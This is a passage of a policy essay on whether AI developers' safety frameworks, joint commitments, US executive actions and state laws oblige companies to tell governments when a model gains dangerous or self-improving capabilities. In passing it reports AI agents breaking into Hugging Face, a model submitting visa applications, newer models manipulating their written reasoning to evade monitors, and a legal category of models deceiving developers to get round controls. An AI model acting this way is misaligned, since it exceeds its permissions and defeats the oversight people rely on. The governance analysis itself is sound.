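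OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or several months in which a model produced each new generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. For example, the step from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's earlier models, would take four weeks.

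A fivefold speedup is far beyond Anthropic's doubling. On Anthropic's illustrative figures, it would mean a gain of about 59,000-fold in a year (nine to the fifth power). The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's test would come too late, because about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the company had to act (seven months at five times the normal pace gives 35 months' worth). It also objects that OpenAI defines neither a generation nor "several months", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card that had no outside evaluators.

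OpenAI gives no test for "superhuman" alongside the definition, so the superhuman agent may not provide an early warning, even if OpenAI intends it as the early sign and the fivefold pace as the late one. The essay proposes that OpenAI halt once an independent body judges that a model can succeed half the time at tasks that take people two months. A government could use a trigger like that more easily, since someone outside the company would know when it was approaching.

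### After a model crosses the threshold

OpenAI does not promise to notify any government when a model reaches either level of self-improvement capability. At High, it requires stronger security controls. At Critical, it halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The framework calls for OpenAI to contribute to public policy when a model reaches certain levels of biological or cyberattack capability, and to consult the US government about nuclear risks, but it lists nothing similar for self-improvement.

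This may change, because OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, has sections on external reporting and model reporting.

Google restricts in-house use more strictly for AI research capabilities than for weapons capabilities. An internal governance body must accept a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before Google releases a model at either AI research level or puts it to "high-risk" use internally. Google may continue developing the model in the meantime. Its promise to share information with governments also covers these levels, but only if the risk is unmitigated and the promise's other conditions are met.

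Anthropic has the longest list of plans. It wants to log all critical AI development in the company and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to study systematically how its models tend to behave and to fund ambitious security research, which it had begun by April 2026. Its commitment to delay development when it holds a clear lead applies to models past this threshold. It would publish its findings in Risk Reports, but none of these steps involves sending anything to a government.

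By contrast, the lapsed notice clause in version 2.2 covered two AI research thresholds. A model reached AI R&D-4, which required ASL-3 security, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It reached AI R&D-5, which required at least ASL-4 security, if it caused the 1,000-fold increase in one year. Both standards are stronger than ASL-2, so reaching either threshold would have triggered a notice.

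On 10 February 2026, while the clause was still in force, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Under version 2.2, failing to rule out the threshold would have counted as crossing it. Two weeks after the announcement, the company replaced the policy. By version 3.1, the nearest equivalent threshold was based on the entire research staff instead of a junior researcher.

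Anthropic probably had to notify the government about Opus 4.6 anyway, because of the model's biological abilities. But the old threshold would have prompted a notice about AI research much earlier than the new one. In version 3.4, Anthropic concedes that adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may be sensible, and the one it removed would be a reasonable first choice.

### What Anthropic publishes, and who reviews it

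Anthropic's 30-day duty to publish an analysis applies when an internal model's risks from automated research or misalignment significantly exceed those the company has already analysed in public. The model does not have to cross the AI research threshold, so the duty could apply well before progress had doubled. The analysis should explain, for instance, how the model's abilities and tendencies change Anthropic's earlier conclusions.

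The 30 days run from Anthropic's own determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making one. A series of models, each only slightly riskier than the last, might also never trigger an analysis, although the regular Risk Reports should eventually cover them. For Risk Reports, however, Anthropic counts any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research as posing significantly greater risks. The 30-day duty is worded almost identically, so such a model should presumably trigger it too, and staff would know whether the company was using a model in this way.

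Outside review is required in fewer cases. Anthropic must arrange it when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time. In the policy's main table, Anthropic seems to promise review of these reports whether or not they are redacted, but the table is only an overview of its plans, so the narrower rule probably applies. Neither version of the rule mentions the 30-day analyses.

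When a review is due, Anthropic must send the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewers see almost all of it and must not have a financial interest in the company. The criteria don't rule out a government body such as UK AISI, but they don't require one.

A review can be useful even when no model has crossed the threshold. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR examined the argument with the help of non-public material and concluded, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support this claim. When METR (2026) posted the original and updated versions of its review in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public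 report.

The trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The August report described the company as of 15 July. Zvi Mowshowitz comments in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. His complaint is strongest for AI research, where the concern is that a month may soon bring much more change than it used to.

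### Who would hear about a model used only in-house

Suppose a developer uses a new model for AI research and has no plans to release it. Progress rises to twice the fastest rate the company ever sustained without AI, the model is clearly the main reason, and the trend points to further acceleration. The company monitors the model's work, finds few problems and judges its safeguards adequate.

| Policy | Threshold crossed? | Who outside the company would hear | Notice to a government? |
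|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (lapsed) | yes, assuming the pace also doubles the 2018–2024 average | a US government entity | yes, with no deadline |
| Anthropic 3.4 | yes | the public, within 30 days of Anthropic's determination; outside reviewers if the next Risk Report is heavily redacted | no, officials read the public analysis |
| Google 3.1 | yes, the acceleration level, if a doubling is "substantial" | nobody | no, because the risk is mitigated |
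| OpenAI version 2 | High, probably; Critical only if the model is a superhuman researcher | nobody | no |

Anthropic's old footnote 18 would probably have added the test results, since the company was not releasing the model. OpenAI publishes test results for "major deployments", and its framework covers important agents that it uses only internally. The framework doesn't explain whether an internal deployment can count as major.

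Google's promise to tell governments could apply if the company judged its safeguards inadequate, but safeguards on internal research are hard to judge. At Anthropic in August 2026, a system that checks agents' actions in advance blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week after the fact, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. These figures come from the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the system misses actions it should block.

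OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that one of the main checks on AI models is getting weaker. Developers monitor models' written reasoning, but *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the newest models can manipulate this text or complete some complex tasks without it. Google's promise no longer applies once the company is satisfied with its safeguards, and Pachocki's warning suggests that companies will have less and less reason to be sure of their safeguards.

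### How close the companies say they are

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also gives figures on the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power.

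To produce it, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group. According to IT之家, the level below full autonomy on that scale means that AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous.

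The 26% can't be converted directly into a rate of progress. If AI did that share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead. It could also be lower, because Claude did both the investigating and the rating, and people may still do the parts that delay everything else. The rise since February is more informative than the level, assuming Anthropic measured both months the same way.

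In its August Risk Report, Anthropic also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The Next Web adds that Anthropic's models have reached the top of its clearest tests, so those tests no longer show improvements. The company is therefore relying more on judgement as it gets closer to the threshold. The in-house example is partly real, because the Risk Report also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic does not plan to release, as Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

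According to Kahn, OpenAI measured that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. In June, the agents' total was still below the human total, Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI believes it has met its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

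Three agents per researcher may fall short of the High level's assistant for every researcher, because an agent-workday measures effort, and three of them may be worth less than one day of a good engineer's work. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. Use is also uneven, with the median researcher spending a little over $600 a day on agents and those at the 90th percentile spending more than $7,000.

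OpenAI has called for a rule requiring AI companies to disclose this kind of progress publicly, and its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) proposes common measurements across the industry. Pachocki also wants safety frameworks like OpenAI's to become mandatory, with government agencies among those enforcing them. Until there is a disclosure rule, OpenAI could add the same duty to the framework it is rewriting.

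### Why steady progress no longer counts

Anthropic changed its doubling test on 8 July 2026, in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared actual progress with the progress Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. Progress now also has to be double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without such a contribution. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas previously it was enough that it "could".

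The difference shows up when something else is slowing AI progress. Suppose that chips become scarce and the yearly gain would fall from 9-fold to 3-fold without AI's help, but AI's contribution to research keeps it at 9-fold. Two years of 3-fold gains would then happen in one year, so progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. That would have satisfied the comparison in version 3.1. It does not satisfy version 3.4, which compares progress with the earlier rate of 9-fold a year and so would require a yearly gain of 81-fold.

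Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. If progress is steady because AI is offsetting a slowdown, there may be good reason to expect it to stay steady. Governments also have some experience with the current pace. And a company can observe its past rate of progress, but it has to guess what would have happened without AI. The new test still depends on that guess, though, so adding a comparison with past progress can only make the threshold harder to cross.

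The main argument against the change is that the slowdown might end. If the chip shortage eased while AI was still doubling the pace, the yearly gain could jump from 9-fold towards 81-fold, and the AI doing the research would already have been in place. Even if progress stays steady, people could lose control of the research, and a company whose models do most of the work is more exposed to sabotage by them. Anthropic partly covers this with its separate threshold for misaligned AI and its test of whether models could replace its whole research staff.

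Crossing the threshold later also postpones compulsory outside review and the promises to delay development in certain competitive situations. Anthropic made the change in the middle of a six-month period in which the share of the work that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26%. That timing looks awkward, but Anthropic explained the change in its changelog, which it had not done when it dropped the notice clause.

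The new test is a reasonable definition of runaway progress, but a government would want to hear about the steady case too. The 30-day analysis might cover it, if Anthropic determined that the model's risks were significantly greater than before. A better trigger for notice may be a figure Anthropic already calculates, the share of its AI research that Claude leads. Anthropic could promise to tell CAISI when that share reaches half, and it would not have to estimate how fast progress would have been otherwise. Someone other than Claude should check the count.

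## Promises made jointly or directly to governments

Developers have also made promises in groups, usually at government-hosted events, and some have signed agreements with a single government body. One company can't quietly delete a sentence from a joint text, the way Anthropic deleted one from its own policy. But joint texts tend to be vague because every company has to accept the wording. None of the main joint promises since 2023 clearly obliges a company to tell a government that one of its models has become dangerous, though the Seoul commitments of May 2024 come closest.

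### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The second commitment appears to be a promise to notify governments. Its heading in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", and the information to be shared includes "dangerous or emergent capabilities".

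The text under the heading is much weaker. The companies commit to set up or join "a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. The forum "can facilitate" sharing information about new capabilities, but is not required to. The companies will "engage closely with governments", but only "as appropriate". A company could keep the whole commitment by joining an industry group and attending its meetings. Within days, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced such a group, called the Frontier Model Forum.

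Most importantly, the commitment makes dangerous capabilities a topic for discussion, but no discovery about a particular model requires a company to send written notice or sets a deadline for action.

The sixth commitment is more specific. The companies promised to publish a report on every significant new model they released publicly, including the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as they could responsibly disclose them. That exception is sensible, but the companies did not promise to send the withheld results to anyone else, even though the government that had just secured the commitments was the obvious recipient. The commitment also did not require reports on models the companies did not release publicly.

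The scope is also unclear. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and GPT-4 and Claude 2 are among the examples given of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover every frontier model since. If it means the frontier at any given time, a model that only matches the best competing model is exempt, however dangerous it is.

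The White House announced voluntary commitments from eight more companies two months later, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and from another in July 2024, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The original seven companies intended their commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, but did not say who would decide when that had happened. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some state and European laws now cover some of the same issues. A company could argue that the commitments have lapsed or that they still apply, but this makes little difference to notification, because they never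 required companies to notify the government. The text is now in the Biden White House's online archive.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The sixteen companies that signed up in Seoul came from several countries and included Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai as well as the large American developers. Their main promise was to publish a safety framework. Paragraph VII of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) covers what companies should do with information they don't publish.

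Under paragraph VII, companies must be open with the public about how they carry out the other commitments. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. They "should still share" the more detailed information with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate".

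Paragraph VII can work as a notification promise. The other commitments include setting thresholds for severe risk, checking whether a model has breached them, and monitoring how close it is. Suppose a developer concludes that a model has crossed its biological-weapons threshold, but leaves the test results out of its public report because they would help someone build a weapon. Under paragraph VII, the developer should give those results to its home government. Neither the 2023 commitments nor Anthropic's current policy provides for this.

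In some ways paragraph VII is also broader than the clause in Google's framework. It applies whether or not a company's safeguards work, whereas Google promises to share information only if a risk is unmitigated. It covers commercial secrets as well as dangerous details. It could also apply to models that a company never releases, because the companies agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

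Companies could still easily get around this wording. They "will" be open with the public but only "should" share the rest with trusted actors, and then only "as appropriate". A company could give the information to an outside evaluator and argue that the evaluator is a trusted actor. It could also send the test results a year after the release, because there is no deadline. The duty covers only information that a company withholds from publication, so a company that intends to publish everything in six months could say it is withholding nothing and tell officials nothing until then.

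The text defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered. For Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that is the US government, even though Google DeepMind is based in London. UK AISI, which has tested safeguards for two of these companies, would have to qualify as another kind of trusted actor.

Companies should also set their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate". They must explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risk, so a company that involves no government can meet this requirement by saying so.

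The signatories also reaffirmed existing good practices, nearly all of them taken from the 2023 commitments. The item on information became "to work toward information sharing", and no longer mentions governments or dangerous capabilities. The shorter wording shows how little the original had settled, though Paragraph VII more than makes up for what it leaves out.

The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Twenty companies had signed the commitments by then, so at least eight were ten months overdue. The commitments have no expiry date, no penalties, and no body to check on the signatories.

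In a lesser-known part of the Seoul commitments, the signatories accepted that their approaches to the commitments might change, and promised to be open about any change, "including their reasons, through public updates". Anthropic gave no reason for dropping its clause in February 2026. It could reply that one sentence does not amount to an approach, or that it still shares the information in practice. But the Seoul promise was meant to get companies to explain such changes, even if only briefly.

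### Testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in August 2024. The institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced that the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and would work with the companies on research into evaluating capabilities and reducing risks. UK AISI has a similar working relationship with both companies.

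The American announcement is a summary, and it leaves out the terms that matter most for notification. It does not specify the minimum period between access and release, or whether the institute gets a version of the model without its safety training, which would show more clearly what the model can do. It also does not specify whether a company must hand over its own test results or its view on whether the model has crossed a threshold.

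The announcement also does not settle whether the agreements cover models used only in-house. It defines access by reference to public release, and a model that the company never intends to release has no release date. The company and the institute could still agree to test such a model, but a company that kept it to itself would not obviously be breaking any public promise.

Testing can still inform a government when nobody sends it a notice. Suppose a developer gives CAISI a new model three weeks before release, and CAISI's staff run 100 hacking tasks on it. The developer's previous model solved 20 of them and the new one solves 70. CAISI now knows from its own tests that the company's models have become much better at hacking, perhaps before the developer's own safety committee has met. Because it has run the same tasks on competitors' models, it can also tell whether the whole industry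 is making the same jump.

Testing has an advantage over a promise to send notice because what the agency learns doesn't depend on the wording of a trigger or the judgement of a company's executives. The agency learns that a new model exists even from the request to arrange a test.

Yet a short test can mislead the agency. The developer may have spent months learning how to get the best performance from its model, while CAISI has three weeks. If CAISI's testers get a score of 40 and the developer got 70 with better tools, the government will underestimate the model without knowing it.

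An extra sentence in each agreement would fix much of this. The developer could promise to include its own capability findings whenever it hands over a model, and to hand over any model that crosses a threshold, even one it doesn't plan to release. The agency could then compare its own measurements with the company's conclusions and ask about any differences.

### The executive order of June 2026

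President Trump issued an executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security at the beginning of June 2026. The next day, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). OpenAI proposed, among other things, writing recent and pending state laws into federal law.

The order itself was more modest, calling for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the access would go to national security agencies and cover the models most capable in cyberattack and defence. The agencies have no authority to approve or block a launch.

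An agency could use thirty days with a model to find out which systems the model could break into and warn their owners. The recipients are also better placed than a standards body to act on what they learn. Someone has to decide that a model is cyber-capable enough to submit, so the government would learn something about the developer's findings from the submission itself.

But the window depends on a planned release, not the discovery of a dangerous ability. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company could comply by giving access the day before launch. A company that discovered a dangerous ability in January and planned to release the model in September could wait until August. If it decided never to release the model, the window would never begin. And on Tech Times' description, a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not obviously be covered.

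Outsiders can't easily find out whether the framework works better in practice. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about it. There are good reasons to keep quiet about a particular model's weaknesses, especially while engineers are still repairing the systems it could attack. Withholding the general terms is harder to justify. Publishing a blank copy of the agreement and a list of the companies taking part would show whether developers have to include their own test results and whether the framework covers any models they don't plan to release, without helping hackers.

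The framework may also be less voluntary than it sounds. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and a company might well cooperate to avoid similar treatment. Such cooperation would give the government more information, but it would not create a promise that anyone else could hold the company to.

### The White House accord of September 2026

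On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord is not limited to hypothetical future systems. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, though they had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments.

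The document is one page long, with a second page for signatures. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces or closely paraphrases most of the text. It opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, in a way that builds trust with customers and the public. Each company should then set up four layers of controls and audits:

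1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
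3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the other three layers, receives their reports, and ensures that the company fixes any problems they identify.

The companies also agree to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. They accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into laws or regulations, but commit to taking them whether or not that happens.

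As written, the accord does not require companies to report any finding to the government. Suppose a company's monitoring shows that a model still in training can design a dangerous pathogen. The people running the controls report this to the board committee, which makes sure that the company deals with it. The internal team and the outside auditor check that the monitoring works. Everyone with a role in the accord has then done their job, but no official knows what the model can do. The text lists each company, its customers and the public as those who should gain confidence from the four layers. It omits the government, although the president signed the document.

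The accord would otherwise be a good basis for a notification promise. Monitoring starts during training, so it covers models that the company never releases. Reports go to a specific committee, which could easily decide when to tell the government. A short clause requiring the committee to forward any serious capability finding to CAISI within a few days would have been enough. The text does not mention AI research, but its list of areas is open-ended, so the companies could add it.

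The accord's first layer should make companies more likely to know about dangerous capabilities, which they must do before they can tell anyone. Directors who hear about a finding may also decide to tell the government voluntarily. But the companies already had testing programmes, and the public had reason to worry about what they did with the results.

Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also told reporters that it was very hard to have somebody get into these models because they are so complex (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If he is right, the government depends even more on the companies to tell it what they find. Neither side announced a way to enforce the accord, and it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super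 Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called the document they signed "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### The task force asks for reports

The administration then asked for a different kind of notification. Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force the week after the signing, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its first action was to tell AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. The cause was an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman's account in *Trump AI directive sparks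 questions* (Gold, 2026).

The task force's leaders warned the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", among other failings. One of the leaders, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

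These are incident reports, so a company whose model could plan a biological attack but had never misbehaved would have nothing to report unless the task force counted capability findings as "other issues". While the system is still being designed, Michael could easily add a category for models that have crossed, or may have crossed, one of the developer's own thresholds. Companies that already record such findings could send them without running extra tests.

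The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). This began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, so the demand for prompt reports rests on political pressure for now.

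### Deadlines for the accord

The September accord had no deadlines, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still calls the accord "nonbinding". On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) set out the deadlines from the White House's statement.

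| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models, an auditor from outside the company, and a public roadmap with dates for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | minimum standards for those controls and, as an aim only, a compliance review by an independent committee of its board |

None of these commitments involves telling the government about a capability. The government will be able to see whether a company has announced a roadmap, and perhaps whether it has hired an auditor, but this is information about the company's arrangements, not its models. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the companies "will aim" to meet the commitments, that there is no clear penalty for missing a deadline,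 and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to monitor.

Faisal also reports that, after days of speculation that a breakthrough had put older encryption at risk, the White House and the six companies jointly stated that recent advances in AI do not pose an immediate, widespread threat to existing cryptography. This suggests that officials and companies discuss what models can do, even though the accord doesn't require it. But this subject was already public, and governments most need to hear about capabilities that nobody outside the company has thought to ask about.

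The task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that four developers set up days after the 2023 commitments. The Forum is convenient for work on shared standards but poorly suited to reporting that one company's unreleased model has a dangerous capability, because the company's competitors might hear about it too. A developer with such a finding would need a private way to tell the government, and Michael's reporting system could provide one if it accepts reports of more than incidents.

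## Laws that now require some of the same information

Governments have turned parts of these promises into law. The European Union's rules for the most capable models have applied since August 2025, and California's since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly require companies to publish their safety policies and report incidents. None sets a deadline that starts when a company finds that a model has crossed one of the company's own thresholds for dangerous capability.

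### California's incident reports

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) reports on incidents and separate reports on the risks of models they use in-house.

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred million billion billion), counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The computing cut-off doesn't take account of what a model can do, so a company that learned to train an equally dangerous model with less computing might not have to report anything about it. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend changes to these definitions.

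A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four things count as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
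- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

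SB 53's list of reportable incidents is narrow. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody died or was injured, so under the wording of SB 53, OpenAI probably had to report the break-in only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

Under the bill's definition of an incident, a developer does not have to file an incident report solely because its model has learned to design a pathogen. The Legislature gave a broader reason for these reports in the bill's opening findings, where it wrote that they would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public.

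Incident reporting used to be less consistent. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, which compares companies' voluntary practices, listed no information on any Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

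### California's reports on in-house models

The other report comes closer to a notification promise. A large developer must send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its models. The summary is due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and gives to Cal OES in writing. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal that accepts these summaries and incident reports.

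The summaries regularly give a government information about models the public may never see, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Neither Anthropic nor Google promises this in its current policy. But SB 53 does not specify what a summary must contain, so a company could apparently comply with two paragraphs that did not name a model, give a test score or mention a threshold.

According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for in-house models with confidential summaries. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

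Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, and Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. But the information may stay within the state government. SB 53 expressly allows Cal OES and the state's Attorney General to send incident reports to the federal government, but that permission does not mention the in-house summaries. If a Cal OES official read in a summary that an unreleased model had become very good at biology, the official would have no clear authority to send that finding to CAISI, which is much better equipped to judge it.

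SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a company built a model for an agency under a contract that barred it from discussing the model with anyone else, it could probably leave that model out of its reports to California.

### Penalties and false statements

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Until 2026, a company that broke its framework risked mainly its reputation. Now a large developer must publish a framework, describe in it how it sets and tests capability thresholds, and comply with it. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

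The Attorney General can now sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its framework, fails to send a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a prohibited false statement. $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

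The ban on false statements may matter more than the fines. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company can stay silent when a model crosses a biological-weapons threshold, but it cannot announce that none of its models has crossed one. Falsely claiming to have told CAISI about the finding would probably also break the law.

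### New York and Illinois from January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, developers will have to file disclosures, publish in detail how they manage risk, and report safety incidents.

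Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations on developers without being specific enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the bill with California's law. The main difference is that developers must report an incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

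*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), written three months before Hochul signed the final text, describes the 72 hours as starting when the company determines that an incident has occurred. Starting the deadline at that point gives companies an incentive to investigate slowly.

The New York Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, will enforce the Act and has broad power to write rules under it. It might be able to specify in more detail what companies have to send without new legislation.

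Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), large developers will also have to send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of in-house risk, and report incidents to the agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours.

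Illinois legislators also addressed the delays that slow investigations can cause. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, the 72-hour deadline starts running when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't reached a conclusion. That version also requires auditors to check each year, from 2028, whether the company has met its duties, including the duty to send summaries. A similar deadline and audits would improve any notification promise, although the Illinois deadline applies only to incidents.

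### The European Union's two-week notice

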